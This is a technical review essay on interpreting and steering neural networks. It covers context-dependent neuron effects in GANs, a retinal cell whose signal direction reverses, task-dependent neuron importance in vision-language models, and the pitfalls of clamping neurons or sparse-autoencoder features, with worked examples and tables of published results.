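In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. One of their networks generated pictures of churches. A neuron in a GAN activates before the picture is produced, so its top images are the pictures that the network generated while the neuron was most active. These images show what appears in the output, so they are better evidence of the neuron's effect on the output than a classifier's top images are. But the evidence is still correlational,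 because a neuron could be active whenever the network generates a door without helping to produce it.

The researchers first matched neurons to objects by intersection over union, as in *Network Dissection*. The generated pictures had no labels, so the researchers used a segmentation network to assign an object class to every pixel. For each neuron and object, they chose the activation threshold that was most informative about where the object was. Often, many neurons matched the same object. In a network that generated living rooms, 65 of the 512 neurons in one layer matched sofas.

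They also compared the automatic labels for that layer with labels from people who had seen each neuron's top 20 images. People agreed on a label for 201 neurons, and the automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these. Most raters accepted 149 of the automatic labels. The other five differed because people had seen only 20 images and the method had used 1,000. For example, one neuron's top 20 images mostly highlighted sofas, but over the larger sample it was mostly active on ceilings. The top images were misleading for only about 3% of these 154 neurons, but the comparison left out neurons whose top images people could not agree on.

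To test whether a group of neurons causes an object to appear, the researchers measured its average causal effect:

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

Here x_on is the picture produced by forcing the group's activations to a high constant k at one location, and x_off is the picture produced by forcing them to 0. The function s is 1 if the segmentation network finds the object at that location and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many random pictures and locations. The researchers also divided by how common the object is, to compare rare objects with common ones.

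An average can hide context dependence. Suppose doors appear at 3% of locations when a group is forced on and at 1% when it is forced off, so δ is 0.02 before the division. The group might raise the probability of a door by 2 percentage points everywhere, or by 20 points on walls, which fill a tenth of the picture, and not at all elsewhere. A researcher has to measure the effect separately for each kind of location to tell these cases apart.

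A layer of 512 neurons contains about 4 × 10³⁵ different groups of 20, far too many to test. The researchers therefore gave each neuron a weight α between 0 and 1 and replaced its activation r at the chosen location with

αk + (1 − α)r

They adjusted the weights by gradient descent to increase the average causal effect, with a penalty on large weights, and kept the 20 neurons with the highest weights. For each neuron, k was its average activation at locations where the network generated a door.

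Most locations in a church picture are unsuitable for a door. The search therefore used locations where half already had a door and the other half would gain one if all 512 neurons were forced to k. This procedure favours neurons that work in suitable places. It also suggests that, in some places, forcing every neuron at one location would not produce a door. If so, the surrounding locations must prevent it.

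### Where the doors appear

Bau and colleagues then set the 20 neurons to the same fixed values at a single location and left everything else unchanged. On five different buildings, this produced doors whose size, orientation, material and style matched each building. At most locations, no door appeared.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They chose the 20 neurons by how well they matched doors rather than by their causal effect, and forced each to the level that it normally exceeds at only 1% of locations. They tested every location of the layer's 8 × 8 map in 10,000 pictures, or 640,000 insertions in all, and counted the new door pixels. The two experiments found the same pattern:

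| What the picture shows at the location | Result of forcing the door neurons on |
|---|---|
| A window | Door appears most easily |
| Bricks or another part of a building | Door appears easily in many places |
| A door | Door can become larger |
| A tree | Door almost never appears |
| Sky | Door almost never appears |

The pattern therefore does not depend on one way of choosing the neurons or their values. It could still be partly measurement error. The segmentation network learned from ordinary photographs, in which doors don't appear in the sky, so it might fail to recognise one there.

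A further test in *GAN Dissection* makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Without using the segmentation network, the test measured how much an insertion changed each later layer relative to that layer's usual activity. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. By layer 14, it was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, so the difference arises inside the image-generating network.

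The researchers explain the difference by saying that later layers can "veto" a door that does not suit its surroundings. The tracing supports the claim that the difference arises in later layers, because the insertion was identical everywhere. But it does not show how those layers keep the door from appearing, and the researchers leave that open.

At least two mechanisms fit the results. A later neuron might need evidence of a building as well as of a door, as in the AND circuit, or sky might inhibit it, as in ReLU(door − sky). The word "veto" fits inhibition better, but both mechanisms give 0 for a door in the sky. To tell them apart, one could insert the door and also set the neurons for sky to zero. A door should then appear if sky inhibits the later neuron, but not if the neuron needs evidence of a building.

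The effect of removing neurons also varies with context. In the 2020 experiments, setting 20 tree neurons to zero removed 53.3% of tree pixels. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, walls and windows appeared. Saying that this removes trees is accurate but incomplete, because what replaces a tree depends on the rest of the picture. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other neurons also contribute to trees.

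In the 2018 experiments, removing 20 window neurons eliminated most windows from conference rooms, but in bedrooms it mostly made windows smaller or fewer. Bau and colleagues suggest that windows are optional in conference rooms but nearly universal in bedrooms. This comparison is weaker evidence of context dependence than the door experiment, which used the same neurons throughout, because each type of room came from a separately trained network with its own window neurons.

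The same work also gives a good reason to use top images. In about ten minutes, the researchers looked at the top ten images for each of 512 neurons and marked 20 neurons whose images contained obvious flaws. When they set these neurons to zero, people preferred the new images to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% when they set 20 random neurons to zero. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real images fell from 43.16 to 27.14, but stayed at about the same level (43.17) with the random neurons.

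Top images therefore predicted the effect of an intervention very well, partly because they already showed the network's output and partly because the distance measure used pictures in which the flawed neurons were highly active. Removing a neuron where it is normally active departs less from the network's usual operation than forcing it on where it is normally inactive.

### A retinal cell that changes sides

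Signals in the door experiment always travel from earlier layers to later ones, but in the retina, context can even reverse which of two cells drives the other.

The retina detects dim light with rods and bright light with cones. Both pass their signals to bipolar cells. Cone bipolar cells excite ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve, but rod bipolar cells don't contact ganglion cells directly. *Rod and cone interactions in the retina* describes the indirect route their signals take. Rod bipolar cells excite A2 (or AII) amacrine cells, which pass the signal to cone ON-bipolar cells, the type that responds to an increase in light. The A2 cells do this through electrical synapses, which carry current in either direction. In bright light, cones excite the cone ON-bipolar cells, which then drive the A2 cells through the same synapses.

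Nath, Grimes and Diamond (2023), in *Layers of inhibitory networks shape receptive field properties of AII amacrine cells*, measured this switch in mice. They recorded from A2 cells while showing small spots of light, then added a drug that blocks the input from rod bipolar cells but not the electrical synapses. They also measured the smallest spot that produced a full response, and how much a larger spot reduced the response, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The light levels in the table are the number of pigment molecules that light activates in each rod per second.

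| Light level | Response lost when the drug blocks rod bipolar input | Smallest spot with a full response | Reduction by a large spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dim (0.5) | 97.7% | 101 µm | 0.07 |
| Twilight (500) | 89.8% | 96 µm | 0.19 |
| Daylight (25,000) | 7.7% | 92 µm | 0.29 |

In mice without these electrical synapses, A2 cells did not respond in daylight, which confirms that their daytime signals come through the synapses. The drug measurements come from only six cells at each light level, but the contrast is too large for the small sample to matter much.

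The differences in the smallest effective spot were not statistically significant, so someone looking for the cell's preferred spot would have found nearly the same one at every light level. Nothing about that spot would have revealed that the cell's main source of input had changed, or that the cone ON-bipolar cells it drives at night drive it during the day. Light also changed the cell's selectivity, because large spots suppressed it only at the higher levels. (Earlier studies in rabbits found that the preferred spot changed size too. Nath and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the species or from how they prepared the retina.)

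Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, uses the A2 cell to argue that the direction of causality within the retina is not well defined, and that assigning separate functions to the retina's cell types is not useful. The example supports the first claim better than the second, because the direction is predictable from the light level and part of the cell's effect does not reverse. According to Strettoi, Masri and Grünert (2018), in *AII amacrine cells in the primate fovea contribute to photopic vision*, A2 cells inhibit OFF-bipolar cells both at night and during the day. OFF-bipolar cells respond to a decrease in light, and by day this inhibition extends the range over which they can respond.

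The reversal also depends on which influence dominates. *Retinal bipolar cells borrow excitability from electrically coupled inhibitory interneurons* found that in light-adapted retinas, A2 cells help amplify the output of the bipolar cells that drive them.

### The same photograph with different instructions

A researcher can vary a neuron's context without replacing the image by changing the task. In *From Heads to Neurons*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) studied versions of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, with about seven billion parameters each. They used 12,000 photographs, each with four tasks: answering a question, transcribing text, writing a caption, and picking the matching caption from 50 candidates. The only change to the photographs between tasks was a blue box marking the text to transcribe.

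Their method, HONES, starts from a neuron's direct contribution to the correct answer:

contribution = z · (w · u)

The neuron's activation is z, its outgoing weights are w, and the direction that raises the score of the words in the correct answer is u. The outgoing weights are the same for every task, but the activation and the correct answer vary, so the neuron's contribution to that score can vary too.

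HONES then takes into account how the task routes information through the model. Wang and colleagues first found the attention heads that mattered most for each task, 30 in LLaVA and 25 in Qwen. They replaced the output of one head at a time with the average of the others and measured how far each neuron's contribution fell. A neuron's importance for the task is the weighted average

importance = Σₕ vₕ · E[max(0, contribution − contribution without head h)]

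where vₕ is larger for heads that matter more and E is the average over examples. A neuron thus ranks highly if its support for the correct answer depends on the heads that the task uses.

Wang and colleagues tested each ranking by silencing the top 1% of neurons. The table shows the average fall in performance across the four tasks, relative to the original score.

| How the neurons were ranked | LLaVA | Qwen |
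|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Average activation | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| HONES without the heads | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |

Average activation did better than chance but much worse than HONES, which fits the mixed results for average activation in the tests of MICLIP. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since HONES uses the correct answers and average activation doesn't. But HONES without the heads also uses the correct answers and did worse than average activation, so most of the improvement came from taking the routing into account. All three activation-based rankings in the paper have exactly the same transcription scores for LLaVA as for Qwen, which looks like a copying error. Correcting it would change an average in the table, but HONES would probably still be well ahead.

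The direct test of task dependence is to silence neurons that rank in the top 1% for one task and measure the effect on the others. In LLaVA, the relative changes in performance were:

| Neurons silenced | Questions | Transcription | Captions | Caption matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important only for questions | −5.9% | −1.5% | −1.5% | −1.3% |
| Important only for transcription | +0.5% | −6.5% | +0.4% | +0.6% |
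| Important only for captions | −0.5% | +2.0% | −6.2% | +0.2% |
| Important only for caption matching | −0.3% | +2.3% | +2.7% | −2.7% |
| Random neurons | −0.2% | −0.8% | +1.1% | −0.1% |

Each group of neurons mattered most for its own task. Silencing the caption-matching neurons slightly improved transcription and captions, but gains this small may be partly chance, since silencing random neurons also improved captions by 1.1%. Describing a neuron as "important" or "useless" would therefore be incomplete without naming the task.

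Many neurons ranked in the top 1% for several tasks, and silencing some groups of these shared neurons did more damage than silencing a group specific to one task. But the damage could differ greatly between the tasks that shared a group. Silencing the neurons shared by questions, transcription and captions, but not caption matching, lowered the caption score by 14.3% and the question score by only 1.4%. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the scores have different scales.

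The content of the photographs also mattered. They all contained text, because the researchers needed something to transcribe. When the researchers removed the text and repeated the test, the neurons that mattered most for captions no longer included any shared with transcription. This may be because the shared neurons process any text in a photograph, which helps with a caption only if the text is worth mentioning. If so, their function would stay the same while their importance changed with the task and the photograph.

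### One role with different results

A defender of neuron descriptions can apply the same idea to the door neurons. They may always promote a door at a given location, while later layers determine whether it appears and what it looks like. Examples on the web page accompanying *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) support this. The same neurons produced only doors, such as a heavy one in a large stone wall and a small curtained one in a hut, and usually had no effect in the sky or on a tree.

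Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour of interest. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and the same intervention can be compatible with several roles. In one of their examples, temporarily silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the singing recovers. The effect of an intervention therefore depends on how the rest of the system responds, as well as on what the component does.

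Forcing the door neurons on shows that they causally affect doors, but "propose a door here" is still a hypothesis about their role, and it needs testable predictions. The neurons might instead turn an existing opening into a door. That would explain why windows are the best places for new doors, and the neurons' top images could look the same under either hypothesis. But doors also appear on brickwork, which is evidence against this alternative unless the brickwork already had an opening. A stronger test would be to find the later neurons that prevent a door in the sky, switch them off, and see whether a door appears.

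Even a correct hypothesis about the role is not enough to predict the output. A researcher also needs to know how the roles of different components depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call the mechanistic organisation. They illustrate it with an experiment on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Both sides had the same role of holding the plan, but researchers could tell that one side could restore the other only by comparing the two interventions.

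The door neurons' effect on an image also depends on how later layers use their output. Top images show little about this because they come from the network's normal operation, in which doors are on buildings. They include no cases where the neurons were forced on in the sky and no door appeared. The label "door" can therefore describe the neurons' role well, even though forcing them on produces no door at most locations.

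The stable-role reply can also become impossible to refute, because almost any varying effect can pass for a stable role if the description is vague enough. For example, an A2 cell exchanges signals with cone ON-bipolar cells at every light level, but this description omits which cell drives the other, and that changes between night and day. "Inhibits OFF-bipolar cells" is a better candidate because it is specific and holds in both conditions. The reply is informative when researchers state the role before the test and the role rules out some possible results.

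### Whether a better unit removes the context

Another reply is that context dependence comes from describing the wrong unit. If a neuron responds to grass only near animals, perhaps the network represents grazing animals along a direction shared by many neurons, and this neuron is a fragment of it. The direction might then respond the same way to every grazing animal. Hu and colleagues partly support this view. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it against smaller and larger units. They also cite evidence that independently trained SAEs can learn different individual features that occupy the same wider set of directions.

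Changing the unit of analysis can remove some interactions completely. In the AND circuit, the effect of h₁ depends on h₂, but the output depends only on their sum. If a researcher takes the direction h₁ + h₂ as the unit, no other direction affects the output. Any single later neuron also has one such direction, because its output depends only on one weighted sum of the neurons before it.

This generally stops working when several later neurons use different weighted sums. Suppose that a layer with two neurons affects the output through three later neurons:

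y = ReLU(h₁ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₂ − 0.5) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

When y is plotted as height above a plane with axes h₁ and h₂, its slope changes along the lines h₁ = 0.5, h₂ = 0.5 and h₁ + h₂ = 1. If two new directions u and v had separate effects that added up to y, the slope could change only along lines where u or v is constant. Those lines run in only two directions, but the three lines above run in three different directions, so no choice of u and v can make the effects independent. An SAE could have a feature for each of h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂, but changing h₁ + h₂ would always change h₁ or h₂ too.

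Choosing different directions within a layer therefore can't always remove context dependence. In the language models that Ma and colleagues tested, SAE features combined more additively than random mixtures of the same features, but never fully additively.

In the door experiment, Bau and colleagues used a group of 20 neurons, chosen for its effect on doors, rather than a single neuron. The result still depended on the location. One could describe a still larger unit, a pattern that includes both the door and the wall around it. That pattern might have the same effect wherever it occurs, but forcing it on in the sky would mean adding a wall as well as a door.

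## Steering a network by clamping a neuron

A researcher who has labelled a neuron "snow" may clamp it to get more or less snow. Researchers now often clamp SAE features instead. Anthropic reported in 2023 that such features could steer a language model, and in 2024 extended the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes one of the demonstrations. The model normally advised walking to a nearby grocery store. When Anthropic clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its highest recorded activation, the model advised walking across the bridge.

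Anthropic used such interventions to control the model and to check its labels, because a correct label should predict what steering does. But a clamp can also fail for reasons other than a wrong label.

### Setting, multiplying and adding

Researchers use the words "clamping" and "steering" for at least three operations. If a is the unit's activation before the intervention and a′ its activation afterwards, they are:

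- setting: a′ = k
- multiplying: a′ = (1 + m) · a
- adding: a′ = a + s

The results differ most when the unit is inactive or negative:

| Activation before | Set to 3 | Double (m = 1) | Add 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

Setting a neuron to a constant lowers its activation wherever it was above that constant, so a clamp meant to add snow can remove some from the snowiest pictures. Replacing the activation a with the larger of a and the constant k avoids this. Multiplying does nothing to an inactive neuron, so it cannot introduce something the image lacks, and it makes a negative activation more negative. A neuron's output is never negative after a ReLU, but its sum before the ReLU can be, as can the entries of a transformer's residual stream. Only adding shifts every activation by the same amount. Ablation is a special case of both setting (k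 = 0) and multiplying (m = −1).

With SAE features, researchers often change the layer's activations h directly. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) gives the common form, h′ = h + αd, where d is the feature's direction and α the strength. Clamping a feature from its current activation z to a value k, while leaving everything else in the layer alone, works out as

h′ = h + (k − z)d

A clamp is therefore an addition whose size depends on the input. If the feature is inactive, z is 0 and the two operations are identical.

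Published descriptions do not always specify which operation the researchers used. In their main text, Ronge and colleagues define clamping as adding a multiple of the feature's own output, which amounts to multiplication. Their appendix describes multiplying the coefficient by the feature's direction, which amounts to addition. The difference matters for their example of a coffee feature that changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, because multiplication could have done this only if the feature was already slightly active.

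### A clamp that moves some images the wrong way

The XOR circuit's output is the absolute difference between its two inputs, |h₁ − h₂|. Suppose that h₁ is 0 on a set of images and a researcher clamps it to 1. Where h₂ is off, the output rises from 0 to 1, and where h₂ is on, it falls from 1 to 0. If h₂ is on in 30% of the images, the average change is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The average suggests that the clamp works, yet 30% of the images move the wrong way. The result also depends on the value of the clamp:

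| h₁ clamped to | Change where h₂ is off | Change where h₂ is on | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | +1.4 |
| 3 | +3 | +1 | +2.4 |

With the clamp at 2, the output doesn't fall on any image, and at 3 it rises on all of them. But the stronger clamps work only by overwhelming h₂. If h₁ and h₂ normally stay between 0 and 1, the output does too, and later layers have never received a 2 or a 3. Increasing the strength until the effect is consistent may therefore make steering fail for a different reason.

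An effect can also vanish in some contexts, as when door neurons are forced on in the sky. An average can hide such differences, which become visible when the inputs that improve and those that get worse are counted separately. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports these counts for vision-language models that have to choose between what a picture shows and what language alone would suggest. In one model, InternVL2, adding a single direction corrected 16 answers and spoiled 6, while steering through an SAE corrected 14 and spoiled 3. The net gains are almost the same (10 and 11), but the first method spoiled twice as many answers. The paper describes its best settings as causing "no regression", which is true of the totals but not of every answer.

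### Choosing units by what activates them

If a label describes only the inputs that activate a unit, clamping the unit based on that label may fail to have the expected effect on any input. The largest body of evidence comes from *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested two layers in each of two versions of Gemma-2, a Google language model from 2024, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept was the label of an SAE feature, which a language model had written mostly from text that activates the feature.

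For each concept, the researchers steered the model while it responded to ten instructions, and tried 14 strengths. They chose the best strength on half the instructions and tested it on the other half. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

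A response that fails completely on any one criterion scores 0 overall. This penalises a model that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge but never answers the question.

The researchers also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. The detection score in the table is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
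|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained only to detect the concept | 0.940 | 0.098 |

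Simply asking the model worked far better than steering with any SAE feature. The last three rows matter more for the argument about labels. Replacing the labelled feature with the one that best detects the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score. The direction trained purely for detection was among the best at detecting the concept but among the worst at steering, so knowing precisely what a direction responds to was a poor guide to what adding it would do.

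Wu and colleagues steered by adding. When they instead clamped the SAE features, as Anthropic had, the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.088, though the gap was much smaller in the larger model. The drop is surprising because the two operations are identical when the feature is inactive. The reason may be that the published equation for clamping computes z without the SAE's activation function. If the experiments did the same, z could be negative for an inactive feature, and even a clamp close to zero would push the model in the feature's direction. That would fit the odd finding that weak and strong clamps had similar effects. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against clamping itself.

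Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that SAE features did badly because people choose the wrong ones. They gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 words that the feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating words that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers added ten times the prompt's highest feature activation to the feature while the model read "In my experience,". They then took the best-ranked word on the list, with rank r and probability p in a vocabulary of V words, and computed

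(1 − r/V) · p

The output score is the increase in this quantity over its value without the intervention.

Among 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models, those in early layers tended to have high input scores and those in late layers high output scores, but few had both. A layer 8 feature that activates on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the text so far had ended in "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess, though nobody would have chosen it for that purpose from the text that activates it.

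The researchers then repeated the AxBench test in the larger model using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 in the other (21%). They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with the lower scores that Wu and colleagues had published. Filtering also removes the concepts whose features have low output scores, while the competing methods were tested on all the concepts. Prompting still scored higher, at about 1.07.

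The output score takes a single pass through the model and finds better features, so it is a good remedy for labels that describe what activates a unit rather than how the unit affects the output. It does not address effects that reverse with context, because it uses only one prompt. In the XOR circuit, this test would give an effect of +1 or −1, depending on whether h₂ was on.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found the same problem with rankings when it compared several ways of ranking features on three tasks. Steering did not improve steadily under any of the rankings as more of the top-ranked features were used, probably because some of those features had little effect or the opposite effect. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) uses no activating examples. To steer a model that follows directions through a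 building, it reads each neuron's outgoing weights, keeps the neurons that promote words for the chosen concept, and sets their activations to a constant.

### Units that serve several concepts

Steering can succeed for the labelled concept and still change other concepts that share the neuron. In the network described earlier, one neuron responds to snow at high activations and to dogs at lower ones, so switching it off to remove snow may also affect how the network responds to dogs.

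Ronge and colleagues found similar cases in Llama 3.1, an open language model from 2024. One SAE feature was labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences". When they steered against it, the model also stopped using the word "exposure" in a sentence about camera settings. Another feature, labelled "references to coffee", activated on the letters "coff". Steering against it made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. In both cases, the effect matched what activated the feature, but the label was too narrow.

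Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose to intervene only when a neuron's activation is typical of the target concept. They record the activation on many texts about the concept and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ. The intervention then applies only inside the range

μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

The neuron keeps its normal activation outside that range. The method assumes that activations for any one concept roughly follow a bell curve, as they did for nearly all the neurons tested in a small Llama model.

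In their main experiment, the researchers tried to make language models fail to recognise one category of text while still recognising the others. They set 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer to zero in Llama, and 50% in GPT-2 and BERT. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first for the target category and then for the others.

| Model and dataset | Neurons always zero | Neurons zero only in the range |
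|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 14 kinds of article | −81.0 / −15.4 | −78.2 / −1.5 |
| BERT, four kinds of news | −27.1 / +1.2 | −26.1 / +1.3 |
| Llama, four kinds of news | −93.4 / −66.0 | −93.5 / −48.4 |
| Llama, 14 kinds of article | −99.2 / −91.2 | −98.6 / −66.3 |

The range made a large difference in GPT-2 and none in BERT, where the other categories had not been damaged. In Llama, it reduced the damage but left most of it. It was better at preserving Llama's general ability to predict text. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse, rose from 7.0 to only 8.0 for the news neurons, compared with 12.8 when the neurons were always set to zero.

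Ranges can't fully separate concepts. If two concepts have the same spread and their averages are one standard deviation apart, only 7% of the second concept's activations fall outside the first one's range. For half of them to fall outside it, the averages must be 2.5 standard deviations apart. Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as limited, but ranges work well only if it is very limited. They also silenced a large part of a layer, so their results are weak evidence of what clamping a single neuron does. In vision networks, activations after a ReLU are often far from a bell curve, and a range centred on the mean may fit them badly.

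Another remedy is to steer with SAE features, which tend to have fewer meanings than neurons. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a late layer of a CLIP model. They set one feature at a time to a constant on every patch of an image and recorded how CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words changed. They measured steerability as the sum of the squared changes. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores about 1, and one that spreads it evenly over ten words scores about 0.1.

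Of 12,000 features, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.1, and about 100 were almost perfect. One of these moved nearly all the probability to "dragon". In a sample of a quarter of the units, features gave access to about 550 of the words and neurons to only about 50. But the sample included about 12,000 features and only 192 of the layer's 768 neurons, so the neurons gave access to more words per unit. The SAE's advantage is that it supplies many more directions to choose from, and Joseph and colleagues report similar proportions of steerable neurons and features.

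Steerability also measures only how concentrated an effect is, so a feature whose top images all show dragons would get a perfect score even if clamping it moved all the probability to "teapot".

### Strength and layer

Joseph and colleagues used a strength of 150 because larger values had no further effect. Researchers often clamp units far beyond their normal range, as Anthropic did with its factor of five. Such clamps give clear demonstrations but push the network into states that did not arise during training. In AxBench, raising the strength made the model worse at following instructions with every method. Arad and colleagues' hair feature produced a good sentence at moderate strength but only repetitions of "hair" at high strength.

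In 2024, Anthropic looked for a safe range of steering coefficients. According to Ronge and colleagues, it steered 29 features and found that coefficients between −5 and 5 hardly affected the model's score on a broad exam. A safe range is useful only if steering within it has the intended effect, and Ronge and colleagues object that a feature would pass this test even if steering it did nothing.

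In their experiments, the useful strength varied between features. A feature for the health effects of coffee changed the model's favourite drink to coffee at a coefficient of 5, but to tea at 6 and 8, and the grammar began to break down at 8. A tennis feature changed the favourite sport from baseball to soccer at 1 and to tennis at 2. At 2, 5 and 10, a feature labelled "references to pigeons and airborne topics" made the model name the American robin as an example of a bird. Features for sadness, for lists and for phrases like "would have" had the effects their labels suggested.

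Some of the odd results may be due to chance, because Ronge and colleagues present one short continuation for each setting and the model sampled its words partly at random. Any small disturbance might have changed baseball to soccer. The pigeon example is harder to attribute to chance, because the same bird appeared at all three strengths. The researchers say they chose examples to caution against generalising from successes, and the study doesn't show how often steering fails.

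Ronge and colleagues also found that steering worked best in the middle layers, had chaotic effects in early layers and did little in late ones. This seems to conflict with the high output scores that Arad and colleagues found in late layers, but the two studies scaled their interventions differently. Ronge and colleagues used a fixed coefficient, which is a relatively smaller push in late layers because, as they observed, activations grow with depth. Arad and colleagues scaled their interventions to the activations on the prompt. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) removes this ambiguity in a vision-language model by expressing each intervention as a fraction of the average size of the activations it changes.

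Staying close to normal values helps with this cause of failure, but it isn't enough for each neuron's value to be normal on its own. When Haider and colleagues replaced the activations of many Llama neurons with a mean, perplexity rose by 7.4 to 8.8, more than when they replaced them with zero. Setting many neurons to their means at once may create a combination that never normally occurs.

### Later layers that compensate

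Later layers may also cancel part of a clamp's effect. Backup attention heads in GPT-2 compensate in this way after ablation, and parts of CLIP do so when researchers replace the activations of a whole layer of neurons. It is less clear whether compensation also weakens upward clamps, because none of these steering experiments isolated it. Clamping neurons in late layers has weak effects, but few layers remain after them to compensate, so this is not evidence of compensation.

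One could test whether later components compensate for a clamp by clamping the unit twice, once normally and once while holding those components at the outputs they had before the clamp. If the effect is larger the second time, they were counteracting the clamp, and a researcher can then clamp the unit together with the components that compensate for it. Choosing units by their measured effect on the final output, as Arad and colleagues do, accounts for compensation but doesn't remove it, because the output already includes the later layers' response.

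### Steering that depends on the input

If the right intervention varies from image to image, a constant one will sometimes be wrong. *IDEEA* (2026) calls using one direction for every input a central limitation of standard steering methods, and several recent methods set the strength or direction separately for each input.

*Dr. No* (2026) steers vision-language models towards declining to answer when they should. It multiplies the steering direction by a gate between 0 and 1, which it calculates from the model's own SAE features for abstention. Steering is weak unless these features are already active, so that the model keeps answering questions it can answer. *SHIFT* (2026) uses two gates in an image generator. One compares the prompt with the target concept, and the other estimates whether the concept is still present in the network's activations. When suppressing a concept, it stops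 steering if the prompt is unrelated or little of the concept remains.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) derives a new direction for each image. It takes the SAE features that are active on the image, multiplies their activations by γ and decodes the result. It then subtracts what the SAE would have decoded without the multiplication. What remains is

(γ − 1) · Σⱼ aⱼdⱼ

where aⱼ is the activation of feature j and dⱼ its direction. The method adds a multiple of this to the image's representation and rescales the sum to its original length, which guards against abnormally large values. As with any multiplication, it can only strengthen what the network has already found. If a misleading background activates the strongest features, it will strengthen that too.

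Whether a gate helps depends on what it measures. In the XOR example, h₁ is 0 on every image, so a gate based on h₁ cannot separate out the images that will move the wrong way. Basing the gate on h₂ instead, so that h₁ is clamped to 1 only where h₂ is off, gives an average change of +0.7 and harms no image. The gate in *Dr. No* and the ranges of Haider and colleagues are based on the units they steer, so they can limit side effects on unrelated inputs but may miss a reversal caused by another neuron. To catch such a reversal, researchers have to identify which other neurons matter, or train the gate on examples where steering helped and where it did harm.

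A better direction may not make steering work where it fails. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* tried steering a model on 12 images, at two layers each, by adding the direction for a target word at the positions of an object in the image. Calculating a separate direction for each image strengthened the effect where steering already worked but did not make it work where it had failed. This result would be expected if the later layers were the obstacle rather than the direction, but the experiment was small and other explanations are possible.

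Restricting an intervention to part of an image has also had mixed results. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that steering the whole image with one direction can change unrelated regions or lay the new concept over the old one, but limiting the change to selected patches lowered the overall score. The paper's own method trains a projector, which converts image features into another representation, partly to keep an SAE's reconstruction error low. Compared with the best earlier SAE methods that used only a vision model, steering with this projector raised the score for removing a concept from 1.06 to 1.43, and for replacing one from 0.99 to 1.46.

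### Switching off what is already active

Many of the clearest successes in vision come from suppressing a unit, which disturbs a network less than forcing an inactive unit on. Zero is a normal value for a sparse feature, and the feature's usual surroundings are already present.

Joseph and colleagues used suppression to defend CLIP against typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. They selected 495 of 49,152 SAE features that were more active on images with added text and set them to zero. Accuracy on three collections of such images rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 points. They chose the features by what activated them, so selectivity can be a good starting point. But they also tuned the selection by measuring its effect on accuracy, and a list of top images does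 not show that effect.

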